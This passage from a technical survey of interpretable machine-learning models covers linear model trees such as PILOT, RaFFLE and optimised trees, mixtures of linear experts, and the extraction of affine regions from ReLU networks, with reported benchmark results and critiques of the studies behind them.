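PLIN can imitate all the others, so it would always win if PILOT simply minimised the error. PILOT instead picks the input and model with the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

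BIC = n log(RSS/n) + v log(n),

where n is the number of training examples in the node and RSS is the sum of their squared errors. The second term penalises complexity. The value of v is the number of coefficients plus a charge for the threshold, which is 3 if the function may jump there and 2 if it only bends.

In a node with 100 examples, PILOT chooses PLIN over LIN only if PLIN's squared error is at least 21% lower. With 1,000 examples, 3.4% is enough. The required reduction therefore grows as the nodes get smaller.

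The algorithm works as follows.

1. Sort the examples once by each input, so that a single pass can evaluate every threshold.
2. At the current node, choose the input and model with the lowest BIC.
3. Subtract the chosen model's predictions from the outputs, and use the residuals as the new outputs.
4. If the model is LIN, return to step 2 in the same node. If it is PCON, BLIN or PLIN, split the node and go to step 2 in each branch. If it is CON, stop.
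5. Also stop if the node has fewer than 10 examples, if a split would leave fewer than 5 on one side, or if the path already has 12 splits. These are the default limits.

Successive LIN steps build a regression on several inputs, one input at a time. PILOT does no pruning afterwards, which is why it is called "organic". For categorical inputs, such as a car's country of origin, it considers only CON and PCON.

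A leaf's formula is the sum of all the fits on the path to it. In the heating example, with temperature x₁ and wind speed x₂, PILOT might build this tree:

| Step | Wind below 5 m/s | Wind of 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|
| LIN on temperature | 8.5 − 0.4x₁ | 8.5 − 0.4x₁ |
| PLIN on wind speed | −0.3 + 0.1x₂ | −1 + 0.2x₂ |
| LIN on temperature | none | 0.3 − 0.1x₁ |
| **Leaf formula** | 8.2 − 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 7.8 − 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ |

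The third step changes the temperature coefficient from −0.4 to −0.5 only in windy weather. A reader can use the leaf formulas alone or follow the steps to see where each coefficient came from. All the examples that passed through the earlier nodes influence a leaf's formula, so it is generally not the best fit to the leaf's own examples.

PILOT also truncates its predictions in two ways. It shifts the outputs to run from −B to B and keeps the running prediction between −3B and 3B during both training and use. When predicting a new case, it replaces any input value outside the range seen at that node with the nearest value inside the range. Friedman's method lacks this protection. On a residential buildings dataset, its mean squared error was 116 times that of the best method because it extrapolated badly on a test case. Truncation keeps the tree piecewise-affine but adds pieces where an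 input's contribution is flat, so the leaf formula alone can give the wrong answer for unusual inputs.

Raymaekers and colleagues tested PILOT on 20 datasets and divided each method's mean squared error by the lowest on that dataset. The average ratio was 1.18 for PILOT, 1.73 for ridge regression, 2.09 for CART and 2.88 for M5. A few very poor results inflate these averages. The medians, in the same order, are about 1.05, 1.10, 1.38 and 1.33, so on a typical dataset ridge regression, which fits a single affine map, did nearly as well as PILOT. PILOT's advantage over ridge came from the datasets where ridge did badly, such as those on concrete strength and bicycle rentals.

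PILOT does less well when its trees have to stay small. In tests by Wang and colleagues with a maximum depth of four, PILOT had a lower R² than their greedy tree on 14 of the 16 datasets. On California house prices it scored 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the greedy tree. PILOT's default depth of 12 allows up to 4,096 leaves, far more than a person could read.

### Greedy and globally optimised trees

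All the methods so far are greedy: they choose the best split at each node without considering later splits. This can fail when splits are useful only in combination. Suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single split improves the affine fit, but splitting on one input and then on another gives four leaves, each fitted exactly by an affine function of the third input.

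In *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, Roselli and Frank (2025) chose all the splits and leaf models together by solving a mixed-integer linear program. Yes/no variables record which input each node tests and which leaf each example reaches, while continuous variables hold the thresholds and the leaf weights. A general-purpose solver minimises the sum of the absolute weights plus a constant C times the sum of the errors. They limited the trees to four leaves and used separate validation data to choose C and the number of splits.

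The tests used 20 regression and 25 classification datasets, each randomly split into training and test data 30 times. The measure for regression was relative absolute error, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1 for always predicting the average. For regression, the greedy model tree in the table is M5. For classification, it is a logistic model tree, which has a linear classifier in each leaf. The figures are averages over the datasets.

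| Tree | Regression error | Leaves | Classification accuracy | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, affine leaves | 0.46 | 2.8 | 78.9% | 2.6 |
| Optimised, constant leaves | 0.58 | 2.6 | 68.1% | 2.7 |
| Greedy, affine leaves | 0.48 | 17.9 | 79.8% | 9.8 |
| CART, constant leaves | 0.44 | 83.2 | 79.9% | 36.7 |

With at most four leaves, trees with affine maps are much more accurate than trees with constants. CART, which uses constants, matches or slightly beats the model trees once it grows many more leaves. The main benefit of affine leaves in these tests is therefore a smaller tree, although each affine leaf takes longer to read than a constant. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a lower regression error of 0.39.

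The optimised tree's small lead over M5 in regression comes from two datasets, one of them about forest fires. The optimised tree minimises absolute error, so it is less sensitive to outliers than M5, which uses least squares. A single linear SVM also beat M5 on both datasets. On the other eighteen, M5 was slightly ahead, with an average error of 0.41 compared with 0.43. Global optimisation gave trees about a sixth the size of M5's with similar accuracy. The limit of four leaves hurt accuracy on some datasets. On Long, for example, the optimised tree had an error of 0.44, while M5 had 0.09 with 43 leaves.

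Most of the larger trees are also not proven optimal. Roselli and Frank gave the solver an hour for each problem. With one split, it took between 0.2 seconds and almost an hour. With two or three splits, it ran out of time in almost every case, and they used the best tree it had found. In some cases the solver's bounds still allowed a far better tree.

One way to reduce the search is to split on some inputs and use others in the formulas. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, Roselli and Frank split only on the number of cylinders, the model year and the origin, and used measurements such as weight and horsepower in the leaves. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.33, with about seven leaves. The model is also easier to read this way, because each type of car has one formula. M5 was still slightly more accurate on this dataset, with an error of 0.31 and about four leaves.

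CLARITree is a compromise between greedy and exact search. For each possible split, it completes the tree greedily and measures the error. It keeps the split whose tree has the lowest error, then repeats this in each branch. In the example with three yes/no inputs, this lookahead would find the right tree.

Wang and colleagues compared CLARITree with STreeD, an exact search method. On ten of the eleven smaller datasets, the two were within 0.01 of each other in R². On the five larger ones, STreeD reached its ten-minute limit and scored between 0.01 and 0.06 lower than CLARITree. Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy tree can be worse than CLARITree by any factor on specially built data, but across the 16 datasets, their own greedy tree's R² was never more than 0.04 below CLARITree's. For shallow trees, judging splits by the affine maps they produce seems to matter more than searching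 further ahead.

### Oblique splits

An oblique split compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. The small ReLU network described earlier has such a boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 4. A single oblique split reproduces this diagonal boundary exactly, while a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate it with a staircase of small boxes.

Oblique splits make the gate harder to read. A weighted sum of temperature, wind speed and floor area is usually harder to interpret than "temperature below 16 degrees". With 20 inputs, three ordinary splits take three input names and three thresholds, while three oblique splits can take 63 numbers (20 weights and a threshold each). The regions are also no longer boxes, so it is harder to describe which cases fall into each one.

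In the experiments by Roselli and Frank, oblique splits often did not improve predictions enough to justify this drawback. They raised the accuracy of optimised trees on 17 of the 25 classification datasets when the leaves were constant, but on only 8 when the leaves were affine. With affine leaves, they helped on only 3 of the 20 regression datasets. This may be partly because affine leaves already combine several inputs, so an oblique split has less to add. There were exceptions, such as a parity dataset on which accuracy rose from 46.6% to 75.6%.

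Oblique splits also make the search harder. On the Banana dataset, which has 5,300 examples and very few inputs, they reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 68.2%. Every ordinary split is a special case of an oblique one, and severe overfitting is unlikely with so many examples, so the solver probably ran out of time before it found a good tree. These results therefore reflect what is practical to train more than what oblique trees can represent.

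### Boosting with linear leaves

Gradient boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their predictions. In popular programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the trees predict a constant in each leaf. Shi, Li and Li (2018) replaced the constants with affine models in *Gradient Boosting with Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees*.

Fitting a model to all the inputs in every leaf would be slow, so each leaf uses at most five inputs, chosen from those tested by the splits above it. To save more time, each new leaf rescales its parent's weighted sum as a whole and adds a term for the newest input, which leaves only three numbers to fit. In one test, these two shortcuts cut training time from 8,444 to 405 seconds, while AUC fell only from 0.859 to 0.854.

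The method was more accurate than all three standard programs on eight of ten datasets, but the gains were modest. The largest was a 5% reduction in error on a dataset of CT scans. On a large physics dataset, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.860. If anything, the comparison favored the standard programs, because Shi and colleagues chose those programs' settings using test results but chose the new method's settings using separate validation data.

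Affine leaves can also reduce the number of trees needed. *LinXGBoost* (de Vito, 2017) compared affine and constant leaves on artificial functions of two inputs. On one function with a sharp ridge, three trees with affine leaves had a normalised error of 0.072, compared with 0.086 for about 50 trees with constant leaves. On another, which drops suddenly to zero and stays there, the error was 0.648 with affine leaves and 0.578 with constant leaves. De Vito found that affine leaves were prone to overfitting and that using more than five trees made the results worse or barely better.

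### RaFFLE: a forest of PILOT trees

A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. It works best when the trees make different errors, but PILOT's conservative fitting makes its trees too similar. In *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2025) therefore loosened the BIC penalty by replacing v with 1 + α(v − 1), where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the value for PLIN falls from 7 to 4. They also dropped the BLIN model, restricted each node to a random subset of the inputs, and kept every tree's predictions between −B and B.

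They tested the forest on 136 regression datasets. For each dataset, they divided every method's R² by the highest R² that any method achieved, so the best method scores 1. They counted negative values as 0.

| Method | Mean relative R² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RaFFLE, tuned | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| RaFFLE, default settings | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Single PILOT tree, untuned | 0.91 | 0.15 |
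| XGBoost, tuned | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Single CART tree, untuned | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Ridge regression | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Lasso (linear regression with few non-zero weights) | 0.58 | 0.31 |

One untuned PILOT tree roughly matched both XGBoost and a forest of constant-leaf trees. However, Raymaekers and colleagues tuned XGBoost over only four combinations of settings, with a maximum depth of 6 or 20 and either 70% or all of the inputs available at each node. They did not tune its learning rate, which usually matters a great deal in boosting. RaFFLE had twelve combinations, although its default version also came out ahead. CART scored low partly because its default settings do no pruning, whereas PILOT limits its own complexity.

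The choice of datasets may also have favoured affine leaves. One of the two collections, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, contains many artificial datasets of the Friedman type, on which PARC also had its clearest wins. The study did not test any neural networks, so it does not show how RaFFLE or PILOT would compare with one.

A separate simulation confirms that trees with constant leaves fit slopes poorly, even in large ensembles. Raymaekers and colleagues generated data from a linear function of 20 inputs and measured how many training examples each method needed to reach 97% of the R² of ordinary linear regression. RaFFLE reached this level, but the random forest and XGBoost did not, even with 6,000 examples.

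### What a forest does to readability

RaFFLE averages the predictions of 100 trees by default. Each tree applies one affine formula to a given input, and an average of affine formulas is also affine. A person can therefore still get an exact formula for a single prediction by averaging the coefficients from the 100 leaves.

That formula holds only where all 100 leaves overlap, and there can be many such regions. Suppose each tree uses three thresholds on each of two inputs. A single tree then has at most 16 regions. If all the thresholds differ, the forest has 300 thresholds on each input, which can divide the plane into 301 × 301 = 90,601 rectangles. To check why a formula applies, a reader would have to follow 100 paths, one through each tree.

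Much like a ReLU network, the forest has an exact formula for each prediction but far too many formulas to list. The tuned forest's score of 0.99 is therefore evidence that affine pieces can predict well, but not that a readable model can. The score of 0.91 for a single PILOT tree is more relevant to whether a readable model can predict well, provided the tree is small enough to read.

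## Mixtures of linear experts

A mixture of linear experts makes each prediction by taking a weighted average of all its formulas' outputs, whereas a tree sends each input to a single leaf. A gate sets the weights based on the input, and training adjusts the gate and the formulas together. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced the design with small neural networks as experts. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994) then used linear experts and arranged the gates in a tree.

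### The model and a worked prediction

Expert k, one of K linear experts, computes aₖ·x + bₖ. The gate computes a score for each expert, sₖ = vₖ·x + cₖ, and turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It does this with the softmax function:

gₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The prediction is the sum of gₖ(aₖ·x + bₖ) over all K experts.

For heating on calm days, a mixture might have two experts: 9 − 0.5x for cold weather and a constant 1 for mild weather, where x is the temperature. Their scores are 8 − 0.5x and 0, respectively. Computing the prediction at 12 degrees takes four steps.

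1. The scores are 8 − 0.5·12 = 2 and 0.
2. Since exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, the shares are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12.
3. The experts' outputs are 9 − 0.5·12 = 3 and 1.
4. The prediction is 0.88·3 + 0.12·1 = 2.76 kilowatts.

At 16 degrees the scores are equal, so each expert gets half. In the tree version, each node has its own gate, and an expert's share is the product of the shares along its path.

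### Training the gate and the experts together

The obvious way to train the model is to minimise the squared error of the blended prediction. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this tends to use many experts for each case, because each expert learns to correct whatever error the others leave. They instead treated the shares as the probabilities of picking each expert, and minimised

−log Σ gₖ exp(−(y − ŷₖ)²/2),

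where y is the recorded output and ŷₖ is the output of expert k. An expert now does well only if it predicts the whole output on its own.

Training uses each expert's responsibility hₖ, the probability that expert k was the right one for an example, given the recorded output. It equals gₖ exp(−(y − ŷₖ)²/2), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all experts. If the house used 1.5 kilowatts at 12 degrees, the first expert's prediction was off by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5, so their responsibilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The gate had given the second expert a share of only 0.12, which was too low for this example.

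Gradient descent corrects both parts a little at a time. It moves each expert's output towards y in proportion to hₖ(y − ŷₖ), and changes each score in proportion to hₖ − gₖ. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Jordan and Jacobs applied to these models, takes larger steps:

1. Compute the responsibilities for every training example, using the current gate and experts.
2. Refit each expert by weighted least squares, with its responsibilities as the weights.
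3. Refit the gate as a classifier that tries to reproduce the responsibilities from the inputs alone.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Step 2 is the same calculation as in local linear regression, with responsibilities in place of distance weights. PARC similarly alternates between grouping points and fitting maps, but assigns each point entirely to one group. A round of EM never worsens the fit to the training data, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

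Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The model had to predict the joints' accelerations from their positions, velocities and torques, twelve inputs in all. A tree with 16 linear experts had 10% of the mean squared error of always predicting the average. A neural network with about the same number of parameters, roughly 1,000, had 9%. A single linear model had 31%, and CART had 17%, or 13% with oblique splits.

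The mixture converged after 35 passes through the data, compared with 5,500 for the network. Five of the network's ten runs failed to reach a reasonable error, and its score of 0.09 excludes them. Methods for training networks have improved greatly since then, so the similar accuracy at equal size is more informative than the outdated difference in speed.

### Soft and hard gates

The heating example uses a soft gate, which blends the experts. A hard gate uses only the expert with the highest score. With a hard gate, the heating model is strictly piecewise-affine and equals 9 − 0.5x below 16 degrees and 1 above. With more inputs, the regions still have flat boundaries, because two affine scores are equal along a flat surface.

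The soft version has the drawbacks of any blend. At 12 degrees, its prediction falls by 0.545 kilowatts per degree, more than the maximum of 0.5 that a reader would expect from the two formulas. The experts' slopes account for 0.440 of this. The other 0.105 comes from the gate, which moves weight from an expert that predicts 3 kilowatts to one that predicts 1.

A soft gate can come close to a hard one if its weights are large. Multiplying all the gate's weights by ten raises the first expert's share at 12 degrees from 0.88 to almost exactly 1, and only inputs within about a degree of the boundary still get a noticeable blend of experts. On the robot arm, EM sharpened the gates on its own. The responsibilities started near one half and ended near 0 or 1 for most examples.

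Hard gates are easier to read than soft ones but harder to train. A small change in a hard gate's weights usually doesn't change which formula it picks for any example, so the error stays the same and gradient descent can't improve the gate because the gradient is zero. A hard split also fits each formula only to the examples on its own side of the boundary. Jordan and Jacobs preferred soft splits because examples near a boundary then help fit the formulas on both sides, which makes the estimates less variable.

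A compromise is to train with a soft gate and then use only the expert with the largest share. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, with a final training stage where they froze the experts and adjusted only the gate. Switching to a single expert can change predictions. In the heating example, it raises the prediction at 12 degrees from 2.76 to 3 kilowatts.

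### When a few experts take over

An expert that happens to do well early in training gets larger shares, which make it learn faster and gain even larger shares. The others may end up unused, a problem known as collapse. Jacobs and colleagues saw a harmless case when they trained mixtures of four or eight experts to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with shares of practically zero. The mixtures still classified 90% of the test recordings correctly, the same as networks with 6 or 12 hidden units.

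Collapse does more damage when the task needs many formulas. One remedy is to penalise unequal use of the experts, but the natural regions of a problem may differ in size. Ismail and colleagues therefore used a gentler penalty. If Uₖ is the average share of expert k over the training data, the penalty is the average of exp(−rUₖ) over the experts, minus exp(−r), and they set r to 1. With two experts, the penalty is 0.32 when one handles all the data, 0.29 when they split it 90 to 10, and 0.24 when they split it evenly. Even use still gives the lowest penalty, but an uneven split raises it only slightly.

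Leaving out this penalty raised the error by about 5% in their test on store sales, which is less than the variation between runs. Leaving out the penalty on abrupt changes of expert from one time step to the next raised the error by 14% with a linear gate and 26% with a network as the gate.

Collapse can also be a useful finding. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that it may mean a single model is enough for the data. If the dominant expert does as well as the mixture when trained alone, the gate is unnecessary.

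### A flexible gate can do the predicting

The main objection to these models is that an unreadable gate can do nearly all the predicting, a danger Cheng and colleagues describe. Suppose one expert always outputs 0 kilowatts and another always outputs 10. The blend is ten times the second expert's share. If a neural network computes the shares, the model can approximate any continuous function with values between 0 and 10, and the two formulas explain nothing about that function. A hard gate limits this problem but doesn't remove it. With 20 constants spaced evenly across the same range, a sufficiently flexible gate can get within 0.25 kilowatts of any such function by picking the nearest constant.

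Ismail and colleagues measured how much the gate matters. They predicted daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores from 30 inputs, using 20 experts and either a linear or a neural network gate. In some versions, the experts were soft decision trees, which blend their branches instead of choosing one. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Model | Gate | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
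| One linear model | none | 1,499 |
| 20 linear experts | linear | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts | network | 671 |
| 20 soft trees | linear | 821 |
| 20 soft trees | network | 548 |
| XGBoost | none | 568 |
| Neural network | none | 458 |

Going from one formula to 20 with a linear gate lowered the error by 201. Replacing the linear gate with a network lowered it by another 627, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the more flexible gate. The formulas may still have contributed to that gain, since a better gate also lets each formula apply where it fits. Replacing each formula with a constant and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this more directly.

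A flexible gate can also make faulty formulas harder to notice. Ismail and colleagues built a dataset in which the output equals the first, second or third input, depending on the group. With a linear gate, each expert put the most weight on the correct input. When the gate was a neural network, the mixture still separated the groups fairly well, but the expert for the first group put the most weight on the second input.

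### What a readable gate costs

The obvious remedy is a simpler gate. A linear gate almost doubled the error on the Rossmann data, but on other data it raised the error little or not at all. On a dataset of credit scores, the mixture had an RMSE of 3.37 with a linear gate and 3.38 with a neural network as the gate, compared with 3.32 for a plain neural network. However, the experts in the linear-gate version were two soft trees, which are not affine.

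Ismail and colleagues tested a linear gate with two or three linear experts on three classification datasets. For predicting which telephone customers would leave, the mixture's AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.851 for a neural network. The mixture scored 0.999 on breast cancer and the network 0.997, and both scored 0.980 on credit card fraud. These are weak tests, because a single linear model was within 0.005 of the network on all three datasets. Ismail and colleagues also took the comparison figures from earlier publications instead of running every method on the same split of the data.

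A linear gate can also be hard to read. The gate for the Rossmann data uses the 30 inputs and the recent errors of all 20 experts, so each of its 20 scores is a weighted sum of 50 terms. To see why the model selected a formula, a reader would have to compare all 20 sums.

Using a tree with hard splits as the gate makes the mixture easier to follow and turns it into a linear model tree. Another option is to give the gate only a few meaningful inputs, as Roselli and Frank did with the splits of their trees. This choice also affects the experts' formulas, because Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the gate's inputs strongly influence how a mixture divides a task.

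### A test with people

Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict whether a model's sales forecast would rise, fall or stay the same when the inputs changed. For each case, participants saw the weights of the linear expert the mixture had chosen, and SHAP values for a neural network. They were right 69% of the time with the expert's weights and 42% with the SHAP values. They trusted the mixture's explanation more in 87% of cases.

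The comparison was biased towards the mixture because participants were told that a positive value meant that sales rise with that input, which is true of a linear expert's weights but not of SHAP values. In one example, the number of customers had a SHAP value of −0.82, meaning that this store's figure pulled the forecast below the average. A participant who followed the instructions would have concluded that more customers lead to lower sales. The study therefore supports the modest claim that people can use a linear formula to answer questions about small changes, but it did not test whether they understood the gate.

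### Linear experts for time series

Linear experts compared best with neural networks in forecasting. Ismail and colleagues used ten experts, each forecasting the next 24, 48 or 168 steps as weighted sums of past values. For electricity use, the experts used values from the previous 336 hours, or two weeks. The gate received the same values and each expert's recent errors, so it could switch between experts when conditions changed.

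The table shows the mean squared error at 168 steps, which is a week of hourly data. "Best network" is the lowest error among four neural networks: an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network, a Transformer, and Informer (a Transformer variant for long series). ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1 record the oil temperature and load of electricity transformers. The last four rows use several input series.

| Dataset | Best network | One linear model | Mixture, linear gate | Mixture, network gate |
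|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| Climate | 0.209 | 0.234 | 0.222 | 0.220 |
| ETTh1 | 0.140 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| ETTh2 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| ETTm1 | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Climate, several series | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.191 |
| ETTh1, several series | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.124 | 0.144 |
| ETTh2, several series | 0.817 | 0.578 | 0.477 | 0.548 |
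| ETTm1, several series | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The mixture with a linear gate beat the best network in seven of the nine rows, and using a network as the gate gave no overall advantage. But a single linear model beat the best network in six rows, and although the mixture usually improved on that model, the typical gain was only about 4%. Much of the mixture's success therefore comes from how well linear forecasts suit these series rather than from the division into regions. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the table does not show how the mixture compares with current forecasters.

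The mixture's access to past errors does not explain its lead. When Ismail and colleagues gave the networks the same errors as extra inputs on the single-series ETTm1 data, the lowest error among the networks at 168 steps stayed at about 0.11.

A small version for electricity use, with three past readings and two experts, shows what a reader can learn from such a model. Its formulas are

−0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃ and −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃,

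where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the readings. If all three readings equal 1, the forecasts are 0.831 and 0.819, so the choice of expert barely matters. Subtracting one gate score from the other shows that the gate mainly selects the first expert when x₃ is high. It also leans slightly towards the expert with the larger recent error, the opposite of what one would expect. Nobody could find such an oddity by inspecting the weights of a large network.

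### Experts that are not affine

Some newer mixtures give up affine experts to gain accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues combined shallow decision trees, linear SVMs and quadratic discriminant analysis under a linear softmax gate. Quadratic discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian, so its scores are quadratic in the inputs and its boundaries are generally curved. The SVM's score is affine, but the method passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. The gate then blends the probabilities, so the full model is not piecewise-affine even where the SVM gets most of the weight.

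The mixture was trained with a variant of EM that updates the gate by ordinary linear regression on the differences between responsibilities and shares. This update provably never worsens the gate's own objective if the step size is below 2, but the proof does not cover the experts.

On eight real datasets, the accuracy with trees of depth three was within two percentage points of the accuracy of a mixture that used only trees. A random forest did better on two, scoring 99% against 94% on wine and 80% against 73% on sonar signals. On the Adult income data, the forest's 78.9% was well below the mixture's 83.8%, but random forests usually score higher than that there. Chatterjee and colleagues did not test a neural network.

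The reporting also favours the mixture. Whenever one expert handled more than 90% of cases, that expert was also trained alone, and the paper reports the higher of the two accuracies. On artificial data, the largest gains over the tree-only mixture, of three to five points, came from datasets where quadratic discriminant analysis handled every case, so the method had in effect selected a single model. Where the cases were split among several experts, the gain was mostly a point or less.

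*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) departs from affine formulas in a different way. The model passes each input through its own small neural network, which produces 128 learned features. Four experts each compute a linear function of these features, which can still be strongly curved in the original input. A gate that takes all the inputs blends the four experts' outputs into one contribution per input, and the prediction is the sum of these contributions.

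On California house prices, this model had an RMSE of 0.451, compared with 0.443 for XGBoost, 0.501 for a neural network and 0.558 for the best purely additive model. On the other five datasets, its accuracy was also close to or better than that of the most accurate black box, except on one about song release years, where its error was 3% higher.

The design makes it possible to measure how much the gate contributes. Xiong and colleagues define additivity as the fraction of a contribution's variance that the input's own value explains, averaged over the inputs. A purely additive model scores 1. They also penalize disagreement between an input's experts, because the gate has no influence when the experts all agree.

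| Penalty weight | Additivity | RMSE on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

At the setting they recommend, 0.1, about 44% of the variation in an average contribution comes from the other inputs, acting through the gate. In a separate test, they made each input's gate depend only on that input, and the error rose to 0.553, about the same as for additive models. That version also had a different number of experts and was trained differently, but the result suggests that nearly all of the model's advantage over additive models comes from the other inputs acting through the gate.

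Xiong and colleagues describe the explanation as one plot per input, with a band between the lowest and highest expert. An input's contribution always stays within this band, whatever the other inputs are, because it is a weighted average of the experts' contributions. But where it falls within the band depends on the gate, which has about 33,000 weights for the eight inputs of the housing data.

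## Extracting affine pieces from a trained network

A trained ReLU network contains affine pieces that predict well, so another way to get a readable model is to train a network and then extract its pieces. Exact extraction recovers the network's own formulas. Approximate extraction merges them into a much shorter list but loses some accuracy.

### Exact formulas, one input at a time

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, an exact method that takes four steps for a given ReLU network and input.

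1. Run the network and record the activation pattern.
2. Multiply out the layers for that pattern to get the affine map.
3. Write one linear inequality for each hidden unit, stating that the unit stays on or stays off. Together, the inequalities define the region.
4. Remove every inequality that the others already imply.

Chu and colleagues prove that the region is always a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The weights of the affine map explain the prediction, and the remaining inequalities explain why that map applies.

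For the two-unit network described earlier, OpenBox would return the map −x₁ − 5x₂ + 13 at (3, 2), with the inequalities x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 4. Dividing each unit's value at this point by the length of its weight vector gives the distance from the point to the unit's boundary, which is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for both units. The formula stays exact as long as the input moves by less than that distance.

OpenBox runs through the training data and stores each new pattern when it first appears, rather than searching for every region, so its running time is proportional to the number of examples. The resulting lists were short in the experiments. The last column in the table is for networks that Chu and colleagues trained with non-negative weights and a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

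| Task | Hidden units | Conceivable patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found, constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Photos of boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Photos of coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy. On coats and pullovers, the constrained network was right 86.7% of the time and the ordinary one 86.8%, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression. On boots and bags, three formulas reproduce the constrained network on all its training images, and the network's test accuracy was 99.9%. However, a single logistic regression reached 99.7%, so using a network improved accuracy very little on this task.

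*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses the same calculation in a method called ReLU Region Reasoning, which also works out how much each input contributes to the predicted probability. The paper compares the method with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of an input. Over 50 runs with different random seeds on a spam dataset, the average correlation between feature rankings was 0.09 for LIME, 0.51 for SHAP and 1 for ReLU Region Reasoning, which is exact. It scores 1 because it involves no random sampling, so the score doesn't show that similar emails get similar explanations.

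Chu and colleagues tested that second kind of consistency by comparing each image with its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave the two images the same formula about half the time, even though these networks had only ten hidden units.

### Why an exact piece often explains only one input

Larger networks divide the data into many more regions. Barua and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three small hidden layers and counted the regions that contained training data.

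| Dataset | Examples | One layer (8 units) | Two layers (8 and 4) | Three layers (16, 8 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes survey | 253,680 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Phone motion sensors | 31,991 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

The smallest diabetes network is itself a readable model. It uses 14 formulas, and one of them applies to two thirds of the test cases. In the three-layer version, no formula applies to more than 5.4% of them.

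On the spam data, the three-layer network has more than one region for every two training emails. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. A list of formulas collected from the training data would therefore lack many that the network uses on new emails, although OpenBox can add each formula when an email first falls in its region.

Images are an extreme case. When Barua and colleagues gave networks the raw pixels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one per image. The formulas were exact, but nearly every formula explained only one image. When a convolutional network first converted each image to 128 features, the count fell to between 3,227 and 6,623.

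Small regions also limit "what if" questions, because a region's formula is unreliable for changes that cross its boundary. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, Barua and colleagues report a median distance to the nearest boundary of 0.145 standard deviations with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. These figures are only a rough guide because, for units beyond the first layer, their stated distance formula divides by the unit's own weights, so it measures distance between the previous layer's outputs, not between flowers.

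### Listing every region

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists every region within a chosen box of inputs, including regions that contain no data. These matter to anyone who wants to know everything a network might do.

1. Treat the whole box as one region.
2. For each unit in the next layer, solve a linear program to check whether the unit's boundary crosses the region.
3. Find the sub-region around any starting point. Cross each of its sides into the neighbouring sub-regions, and continue until no new ones turn up.
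4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each sub-region for the next layer.

The search finds every sub-region because each one can be reached from any other through shared sides. A straight line between any two points of a convex region stays inside it, and one endpoint can be shifted slightly so that the line crosses the boundaries one at a time.

The table shows how many regions Wei and colleagues found in trained networks with one hidden layer.

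| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

Each training dataset had 200 examples, so at least 99.99% of the regions in the largest network contained no training example. Further training can also increase the number of regions. In a network with four residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, the count rose from 5,658 after 100 passes through the data to 21,263 after 5,000.

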